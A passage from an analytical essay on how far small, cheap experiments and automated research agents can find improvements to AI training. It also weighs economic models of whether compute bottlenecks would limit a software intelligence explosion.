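| Mixture of experts | 6 × 10^17 for one early model; total unknown | 6 × 10^17 | Disputed |
| FlashAttention | 6 × 10^20 | Negligible; timing one layer is enough | Mainly with the length of the text |
| RLHF | 5 × 10^21 for the largest InstructGPT, after pretraining | About 5 × 10^19, after 2 × 10^21 of pretraining | Probably, but nobody has measured it cleanly |
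| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 10^23 for R1-Zero, after pretraining | A small gain in GPT-J, after 1.5 × 10^22 of pretraining | Probably, but nobody has measured it cleanly |
| Muon | Under 10^19 per early run; total unknown | Under 10^19 | Disputed; it may shrink in larger models |
| Data filtering | 3 × 10^21 for one early method | About 10^17 per run on some tests | It shrinks when good text runs short |

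The later tests in the third column were run with hindsight, so they leave out the compute needed to search among ideas that might all have failed.

For RLHF and reasoning, most of the compute went into pretraining the starting model. Including pretraining raises the smallest scale for RLHF about fortyfold, from 5 × 10^19 to over 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

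## What automated research agents have found with cheap experiments

Automated research agents are language models that edit training code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Their logs include the failures that papers leave out, so they provide some evidence of how many small experiments it takes to find a method that works. So far the agents have found many small improvements, but only some of these have been tested in a larger model.

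### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which repeats four steps:

1. The agent reads the training code, its instructions and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It changes the code.
3. It trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
4. It keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better, and otherwise undoes it.

The time limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to the blog Garry's List. Each experiment uses about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP on an H100.

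Fortune (2026) reported that the agent in Karpathy's best-known search ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take one GPU 58 hours, so this private version of autoresearch must have used shorter runs or more than one GPU.

The agent had worked with a 12-layer network from nanochat, Karpathy's open project for training small language models. Karpathy then tested its changes in a 24-layer network. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100s take to train a model that matches the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. With the agent's changes, the 24-layer network reached that level in 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, an 11 per cent saving. Doubling both the depth and width of a network gives its layers eight times as many parameters, and training it on proportionally more text takes up to 64 times as much compute.

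Most of the saving came from using less text, 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. That puts the compute-equivalent gain at about 1.09x, or an average of less than half a per cent for each of the 20 changes. Karpathy measured the gain against a recipe that he and others had already tuned, which makes it more credible than a similar gain over a weak baseline. He also ran the new recipe five times, which was sensible because three of his seven runs of the previous recipe had missed the GPT-2 target.

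A few days earlier, a human contributor had made a larger improvement by finding a better training dataset. With that dataset and a slightly smaller network, the time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success.

nanochat also provides an example of a setting that did not carry over. Its batch size of about 500,000 tokens suited the 12-layer network, but Karpathy found that a 26-layer one did better with a million. He replaced the fixed number with a formula that depends on depth. An agent that tunes only the small network would have no way to notice the problem.

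### Known ideas and new ones

Several commenters in a Hacker News thread objected that autoresearch mostly reinvents automatic tuning. One argued that Bayesian optimization, an older method that uses past results to choose the next settings to test, would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any part of the code, but acknowledged that it seems to default to something like tuning when its instructions are vague. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. The agent did more tuning and made some changes to the architecture, and the time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The architecture changes were new to nanochat, but the speedrun had apparently already used them.

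Human contestants also rely heavily on existing techniques. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the speedrun's 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 by the origin of their techniques. Contestants made training 31 times faster over that period. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques for 3.0 and newly invented ones for 1.6.

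In the contest's history, four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate and describes their ideas as imported or adapted. These ideas include a faster program for calculating the loss and a higher minimum learning rate. One agent also discovered that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records is a very small sample and recent human records look similar.

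Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code behind 19 speedrun records and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. A year later, much newer models were finding comparable improvements without hints.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 searches with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access, and started from a tuned model that needed 3,290 steps to reach the contest's target loss. The claimed figure for the latest human entry was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting model and the human entry. The next best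 model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54 per cent.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Almost every model arrived at similar ideas, all close to published ones, which the models may have read about in training. The differences between models came mainly from how they ran experiments. Weaker ones dropped an idea after one run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it, and xAI's Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change this way. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, removed old changes that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that had each been harmful alone and found some pairs that helped.

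Fable's best search lasted 8.7 days. If its eight chips ran throughout at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they performed about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 20 times the higher estimate for the experiments in the transformer paper. A shortage of compute therefore probably does not explain the lack of new ideas. The contest may partly explain it, because it rewards better optimizers for a small model and gives an agent little reason to invent a new architecture. Prime Intellect's researchers could not tell whether the set-up or the models caused this.

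The start-up Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports a validation loss of 0.9109 bits per byte on the autoresearch task, compared with a previous best of 0.9372, and describes this as a 1.3x speed-up to the same loss. According to AI Engineer (2026), several dozen people and hundreds of their agents produced the previous best. Recursive's system fed the attention layers information from lookup tables of two- and three-token sequences. METR had already described a human speedrun record that used a table of token pairs, a technique that combined earlier ideas. Recursive also cut the speedrun record by less than 3 per cent, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. These are the company's own measurements, though it has published material from the runs for others to inspect.

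In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim to novelty. Their system ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of designs whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, and they count 105 of the resulting architectures as state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times as large as Mamba2's. The new architectures are variations within a family that people had already invented.

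By August 2026, no agent had been shown to find an advance on the scale of the transformer from cheap experiments. This is only weak evidence that agents can't, because people have also found very few such advances, and most of the agents' searches lasted days and had a narrow target.

### Which results held in larger models

A five-minute limit favours methods that learn quickly at first. One Hacker News commenter worried that an agent might choose a change that speeds up learning in the first five minutes but limits how good the model can eventually become. Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in reinforcement learning, where small batches did better early on and worse later.

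The five-minute limit also favours small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP has only about 32 million parameters. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent that first enlarged its network, found that this had stopped helping, and added a sparse memory that stores more information with little extra compute. It then made its biggest improvement by shrinking the rest of the network so that the model could train in time. Shrinking suited the short run, but it doesn't show what size would be best for a longer one. The sparse memory might be more widely useful, as mixture-of-experts layers have been, but confirming that would require a test with more compute.

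Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine known components, including attention and Mamba layers, into models with millions of parameters. The researchers then scaled the most promising designs up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. All 14 selected designs beat that of Meta's Llama 3.2 at 1 billion parameters. One all-transformer design improved accuracy on practical tests by 2.4 per cent, and one hybrid improved it by 3.8 per cent.

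Pepe and colleagues also report that another of the transformer designs "scales" 54 per cent faster than Llama 3.2. If this means that its scaling exponent is 54 per cent larger, the formula for the compute-equivalent gain gives

growth per tenfold increase in compute = 10^(1 − 1/1.54) ≈ 2.2

The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows only 1.9-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A design with a slope as steep as claimed would be a major discovery, so the claim needs testing with independent training runs over a wide range of compute. The modest improvements at 1 billion parameters give little sign of such an advantage.

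Searching with small models and scaling up the winners doesn't require an agent. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) used a conventional search program to combine similar components. Its designs had lower loss than Llama 3.2 at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, with accuracy gains of up to about 2 per cent. Pepe and colleagues, who include Acun, report that their agents' designs did better than Composer's. Both results suggest that small models can be good enough for choosing among arrangements of known layers.

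Other agents have worked directly at larger compute budgets. Hugging Face gave one 11,000 H100-hours to choose the training data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture raised the average score to 62.8 per cent, from 58.8 per cent with a mixture designed by people. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the budget comes to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the search was not small by historical standards. The best mixture also differed between two ways of scoring the runs. Hugging Face lists larger training budgets as a next step, and the best mixture could change at those budgets, as the best data filter does.

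### Faster code

Agents can improve a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, without a scaling ladder. They can check its output and time it within seconds, as with FlashAttention. Recursive chose its tasks partly because they had clear measures of success, quick feedback and little random variation. On SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 kernel-writing tasks from real workloads, its system raised the best score from 0.699 to 0.754. A score of 1 represents the estimated best possible performance, so this closed 18 per cent of the remaining gap.

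The best-known example at large scale is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication kernel for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Google made both measurements itself, but it measured the benefit in the large system, so it did not have to extrapolate from a smaller one.

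Anthropic's figures for training code are much higher. The company tests how much its models can speed up a small training program, and reports that the speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats the 52x figure. The test appears to be the one Prime Intellect describes as optimizing a model on a machine without GPUs. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked the result.

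Anthropic's figures show that its models have become much better at optimizing code, but a 52x speed-up does not mean that Claude has found a method that saves 98 per cent of the compute in a modern training run. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original program was, and code that does the same arithmetic faster has a compute-equivalent gain of 1x. Similarly, people achieved the 31x improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun largely by adding known techniques to simple code, and agents that start from the current record now gain a few per cent at a time.

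The gains from faster kernels are also limited. FlashAttention-3 already reached 75 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so no program could do the same arithmetic on that chip more than a third faster. The gains from a steeper scaling slope have no such limit while the trend lasts, but an agent can't measure the slope by timing a single operation.

### The cost of a scaling ladder

A ladder with runs at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP uses 1.11 × 10^19 FLOP, about 11 times as much as a single run at 10^18. An agent also needs the old method's results at each scale, but it can reuse them for every idea. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a week, and the table shows how many ideas an agent could test with that much compute.

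| Test for each idea | Compute per idea (FLOP) | Ideas per week |
|---|---|---|
| One five-minute run | 1.2 × 10^17 | 16,000 |
| One run at 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1,900 |
| Runs at 10^17 and 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1,800 |
| Full ladder to 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 170 |
| Full ladder, three learning rates per rung | 3.3 × 10^19 | 58 |

When an idea is tested in a series of training runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, the largest run uses about 90 per cent of the total. An agent that already tests ideas at 10^18 FLOP could therefore add a run at 10^17 FLOP for 10 per cent more compute and get a first estimate of how each idea's benefit changes with scale. If it then tested only the most promising tenth of ideas at 10^19 FLOP, it could still examine about 920 ideas a week.

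If the agent ran every idea at 10^17 and kept the best tenth at each stage, it could start 6,500 ideas a week. But if it ranked them only by current performance, it would discard any method that starts behind and later overtakes the others, as the transformer did in Amazon's experiments on speech. The agent would also have to consider how quickly each method improves with scale.

Random variation probably isn't the main obstacle to measuring slopes. Prime Intellect required the average loss over eight runs to be less than 3.27859, about 0.0014 below the target. A method that only matched the target would pass by luck roughly once in a thousand attempts, which implies that a single run's loss varies by about 0.0013. Suppose a method's gain doubled from 1.5x to 3x between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. With the transformer exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, its advantage in loss would grow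 by about 0.09. If runs at both scales were this noisy, the random error in that growth, which depends on four runs, would be only 0.0026.

Poor tuning is a bigger risk, because it can change the loss by far more than 0.09. The best settings can shift between rungs, as nanochat's best batch size did, and retuning at every rung quickly uses up the budget. Testing thousands of ideas also makes it more likely that some will look good by chance. The best of 700 useless changes would typically look about three standard deviations better than the baseline, so an agent has to repeat its apparent successes.

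Agents may be able to get more information from each ladder of training runs. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* presents an agent that searches for formulas to fit existing training results. On every task in the study, its formulas extrapolated more accurately than the ones people had devised. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains an agent to choose settings for expensive runs from the results of cheaper ones. The cheaper runs go up to 3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, and the expensive ones have 7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The expensive runs use less than five times as much compute as the largest cheaper run, which would take one H100 about five days.

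Compute for experiments is a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research, according to a July note by METR (2026) that proposes putting a monetary value on agents' improvements. The method works best when extra effort brings fairly smooth returns, which is more true of steady tuning than of rare, large advances. A good score would therefore reveal little about an agent's chances of finding an advance as important as the transformer.

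An agent could also save compute by predicting results instead of running every experiment, but judging ideas without testing them has a poor record. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites expert reviews in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but did not work when researchers tried them. Simulations can also mislead. In one of Prime Intellect's searches, the model Kimi K3 used a simulation to make Muon's central calculation more exact, but the change slightly raised the loss in a real training run.

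*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains research agents with a second model that predicts experiment outcomes, so fewer real runs are needed. The predictor could help an agent skip obviously bad ideas. But if it was trained mainly on short runs, its training data will include few examples of methods that start badly and improve with scale, which are the methods a scaling ladder is meant to find.

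## Whether cheap experiments could sustain a software intelligence explosion

Suppose an AI company could replace its researchers with millions of copies of a system as good as any of them, without adding chips. The copies could write code and propose ideas very quickly, but each training run would still take as long as before. In a software intelligence explosion, better methods would let the company run more copies or smarter ones, which would find still better methods, and progress would keep accelerating. Whether this could happen depends partly on how much the copies could learn from small runs.

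### Finding methods and using them

A shortage of chips could slow both the experiments that show researchers which methods work and the training runs where those methods produce gains. Epoch AI points out that existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave out the need for compute in training runs. These models treat software progress as the result of research effort, or of effort and experiments, but some measured progress came from using a few known methods in ever larger runs. That source of progress would end if the amount of hardware stopped growing.

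Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2025) sets out the sceptics' case in order to dispute it. Sceptics argue that machine learning is empirical, so progress requires experiments. A huge AI workforce could learn more from each experiment, but only up to a point, and each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last. They therefore expect progress to speed up at first and then slow down.

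Josephson attributes most past gains to methods that look unpromising in small runs, so he expects the pace of progress to depend on how easily AI systems can find such methods. Gundlach and colleagues likewise worry that limits on compute could hinder both the discovery and the use of these methods.

### Unlimited labour with fixed compute

Economists describe this kind of shortage with a formula called a CES production function:

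Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of human and AI labour, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits how much adding more of the other can raise Y.

Davidson sets α to 0.5 and the present values of K, L and Y to 1. If ρ is −0.2 and labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero, which leaves

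Y = 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Even an infinite number of AI researchers could then make progress only 32 times as fast as today. The table shows the speed for other amounts of labour and values of ρ.

| Labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.0x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 3.9x | 6.0x | 7.7x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 4.9x | 10x | 18x | 32x |
| 100,000x | 5.5x | 20x | 66x | 316x |
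| Unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | 1,024x | no limit |

Epoch AI's argument used a value of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2x and 100x. Davidson doubts that any of these numbers apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically observed only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. He thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. He bases that belief on his own reasoning and conversations with AI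 researchers rather than on measurements.

He also writes that the choice of ρ within his preferred range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The choice seems to matter sooner in the table, where 1,000 times as much labour makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Under the usual assumption that firms minimise costs, compute's weight, α, equals its share of research spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, α would be two-thirds, and the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 would fall from 32x to 7.6x.

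Progress can still be very fast under a ceiling. Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) within a year and without new hardware. If methods now improve 3x a year, this would require about 10.5 years' worth of progress in one year. With a ρ of −0.2, about 1,000 times as much labour would be enough, provided that ideas did not get harder to find, but with a ρ of −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough.

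### Smaller, cheaper and better experiments

The formula treats compute as a fixed input, but researchers care about what they learn from it. If they could extrapolate from ever smaller runs, as Davidson suggests, they would learn more from the same chips. Josephson replies that "small" runs at leading laboratories are already large, but he partly agrees. He thinks runs of this size probably give enough signal to identify promising methods without constant runs at frontier scale, if researchers have good judgement and some theory to guide them.

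Josephson's answer carries more weight for export controls than for an intelligence explosion. A developer cut off from advanced chips can't run experiments of that size, but an explosion would presumably begin at a company that can, and its hardware would be fixed at a very high level. Suppose such a company devoted a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 170,000 H100-equivalents, to scaling ladders with three rungs, each ten times the size of the last. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could test this many ideas:

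| Largest run in the ladder (FLOP) | Ideas tested per day |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 530,000 |
| 10^21 | 5,300 |
| 10^23 | 53 |
| 5 × 10^24, 1 per cent of Grok 4's estimated compute | 1 |

If a series of increasingly large training runs, up to 10^21 FLOP, is informative enough to judge an idea, the company is more likely to run short of good ideas than of chips. But if every idea needs a run at 1 per cent of frontier scale, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

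Experiments also need less compute as training methods improve. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. A sceptic can reply that the best model the laboratory can train also improves, so the number of experiments it can run near the frontier stays the same. And when the gains from a method grow with scale, small runs save proportionally less compute than large ones.

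Davidson's reply works better for post-training. A laboratory with a fixed amount of hardware would still have every model it had pretrained. Its AI researchers could start reinforcement learning experiments from those models without repeating the pretraining, as the small teams that followed DeepSeek did with models they downloaded.

Davidson also notes that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. The argument is weaker if algorithmic gains grow with scale, because larger training runs could then have kept measured progress fast even if researchers were finding fewer new methods. The world total may also be the wrong measure, since a company that spends 100 times as much on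 its final training run can increase its budget for experiments by the same factor.

Automated researchers might also save compute through better judgement, by proposing better ideas, designing more informative tests and stopping hopeless runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

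This reply gets some support from Porian and colleagues, who corrected Kaplan's rule using little compute, mostly by noticing flaws in the set-up. They had hindsight, but an AI workforce could check a set-up far more thoroughly than a few people can.

### What AI companies spent on staff and compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, rather than manufacturing data, which can't show how well labour replaces compute in AI research.

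A company that minimises its costs should divide its spending according to

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If σ is 2.58, the company will use six times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much.

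Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if the two were substitutes.

They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x × K_research / K_training

K_training is the compute for the company's models in that year, and x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimate changed so much because training runs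 grew faster than compute became cheaper. Each near-frontier experiment therefore cost more over time, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute.

The two estimates have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu model the improvement of algorithms as

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort, θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If compute and labour are substitutes, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If they are complements, F has an upper limit and φ alone must exceed 1. But if φ exceeds 1, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI,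 which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They are rightly cautious about both results. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs used the other 10. Part of the gap must come from what each source counts as an experiment. Getting the ratio wrong would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

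The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute causes a further problem in the second estimate, because it puts the same series of numbers on both sides of the regression. The estimate then depends on how headcount changed with prices at four companies that were all growing quickly, which is weak evidence for a conclusion about millions of AI researchers.

### How far experiments extrapolate

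The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. They represent this with an extrapolation factor, x. Any constant x gives the same estimate of σ and the same conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers could raise x from 50 to 5,000, a laboratory would have 100 times as many effective near-frontier experiments without buying more chips. Better judgement could raise the limit on progress in this way, which simply adding labour to the formula can't do.

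The historical cases suggest that x varies enormously with what researchers want to predict. Porian and colleagues predicted the best model size for a compute budget 23,000 times the largest they had used, while most of Khatri and colleagues' forecasts for reinforcement learning extended to only twice the length of the run they were based on.

A single value of σ for all AI research may therefore be misleading. Davidson argues that researchers need only one route to better AI that isn't limited by compute, because they will use whichever route works best. Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that AI speeds up some parts of training and the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If two necessary processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them need almost no compute, the total falls by only about half. They expect AI to help most where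 results are easy to check, as with faster code, and least with new architectures. The agents tested so far roughly fit this description, and the largest gain in the historical record came from a change in architecture.

### Progress at a fixed budget

Forethought's 2026 article on scale-dependent algorithms argues that such algorithms could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. The argument that they make it less likely starts from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. In that version, better methods made training 21,400x more efficient between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose training runs grew at the historical rate, which is a doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155x, a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual rates from the same study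 of 2.5x at frontier scale and 1.5x at small scale, or doubling times of about 9 and 20 months.

A slower starting rate makes an explosion harder to reach. At one doubling every 13 months, methods improve 1.9x a year, so progress would have to speed up 18-fold to meet Davidson's definition. With a ρ of −0.2, this would take about 37,000 times as much labour instead of 1,000 times.

However, the rate is slow more because 10^18 FLOP is a tiny budget than because the budget was fixed. On the same assumptions, a developer with enough chips for the largest runs of 2025 throughout the whole period would have received the transformer's full gain at that scale immediately, and the total gain by 2025 would again have been 21,400x. Progress would have jumped and then almost stopped until somebody made another discovery of similar importance. The historical rate at 10^18 FLOP is therefore a poor guide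 for a laboratory whose hardware stops growing today. How often researchers can find methods with large gains at its present scale matters much more, and such discoveries have been rare.

Forethought's optimistic argument is that past discoveries may be a poor guide to how many remain. Some methods only start to help above a certain scale, so new ones become available as compute budgets grow, and researchers have had little time to look for the most recent of these. If an explosion began when the largest runs used 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods to find that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. Forethought draws an analogy to the human brain, which it describes as largely a scaled-up primate brain that can nevertheless do many things no other primate's can. The analogy makes it plausible that large systems leave room for new kinds of improvement, but it doesn't show how many there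 are or how much compute finding them would take.

Epoch AI describes two ways around the shortage of training compute. Researchers could find methods that raise performance greatly at the present scale, even if they do little for small models, or they could accumulate many gains that don't depend on scale. Anson Ho, who wrote the overview, suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already. But he thinks that much progress comes from better data, and that the argument about scale may apply less well to data. AI capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he considers better data the more likely explanation. If so, AI systems that build better training tasks might keep progress going without larger runs.

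Despite these disagreements, the forecasts are fairly close. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year on fixed hardware. Ho puts the chance of software progress that fast at around 15 per cent.

### Limits on training runs

If many gains depend on scale, limits on the size of training runs could stay effective for longer. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal also includes possible restrictions on AI research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods, roughly half of Grok 3's estimated compute. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the capped run would match one of only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than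 GPT-4's. The gains from methods that developers already know would also stop growing once training runs stopped growing.

Such a cap would do little to prevent the experiments. None of the 36 innovations Barnett studied took as much as 10^24 FLOP in reported experiments. Researchers could still discover methods that mainly help at scales above the cap, and anyone who broke the agreement or waited for it to end could use them.

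Forethought is more sceptical of plans to let training runs grow while holding back research on methods. One such plan, AI 2040, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Larger runs would make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, somebody would soon find it, because even a bad implementation would look far better than an LSTM (say, 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a good one). A method discovered late could also have a larger immediate effect, since one that would bring a 3x gain today might bring 100x after years of growth in compute.

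### The feedback loop in 2026

AI systems already contribute to AI research, so economists can ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

1. How much faster methods improve when research effort grows faster
2. How much research effort rises when AI models become more capable
3. How much more capable models become when methods improve

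If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with human labour and hardware held constant. They set the first quantity to 1 because methods improved about threefold a year in the estimate they use, and research inputs also grew about threefold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the second quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

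The recent figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive by spring 2026. If AI brought no clear benefit in early 2025, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, this is a gain of 9 per cent a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also expect the effect of each point to keep growing, so the threshold could still be crossed soon.

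The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of software progress, which determines the first quantity. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other rates, still assuming threefold growth in research inputs.

| Improvement in methods per year | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 10x, Epoch AI's best guess | +7% |
| 3x, used by Cunningham and colleagues | +15% |
| 1.9x, at 10^18 FLOP in the earlier Gundlach study | +26% |
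| 1.5x, at small scale | +42% |

The reported 9 per cent would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration under Epoch AI's guess, but far too little under the small-scale rate. The 10x guess includes post-training, and research inputs may have grown more than threefold in the years it describes, so the first row probably overstates how easy acceleration would be. Scale-dependence also undermines the third quantity. Cunningham and colleagues take it from the relation between training compute and capability, which is valid only if better methods and more compute are interchangeable. They acknowledge that this may not hold if gains grow with scale.

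AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company's stock of hardware is fixed, compute for AI researchers has to come from experiments, training or customers. The table of ceilings assumes that labour grows a thousandfold while everything else stays the same, which isn't possible with fixed hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves shortages of experimental and training compute, and the division of compute among these uses, to later work.

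### Experiments on research itself

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued since 2025 that the debate needs experiments more than further theory. They proposed measuring how much software progress comes from data, randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much less they discover with fewer chips, and testing how reliably methods that work in small runs also work in large ones. In 2026, Epoch AI again called for tests of individual methods at larger scales and for measurements of progress in post-training.

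Other researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Patel and Han separated data from training recipes at budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP, and the *DataDecide* project measured how well small models rank datasets for larger ones. Nobody seems to have run the randomised trial, or at least nobody has published one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial, varying both labour and compute, among the data they wanted, and noted that it would be expensive.

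They suggest a cheap substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help set the weights in the production function but could hardly determine ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up progress 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if it is 0, a difference no manager could detect. With 100 times as much labour, however, progress speeds up 3.9-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 10-fold if it is 0.

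Their other suggestion, using AI agents in place of human researchers, could cover such a wide range. An experimenter could give some groups of agents 100 times as much thinking time as others, vary the compute for training runs separately, and compare the methods they found. To learn about scale-dependent gains, someone would have to test those methods in much larger runs than the agents could use. Tests near frontier scale would require a frontier laboratory's resources.
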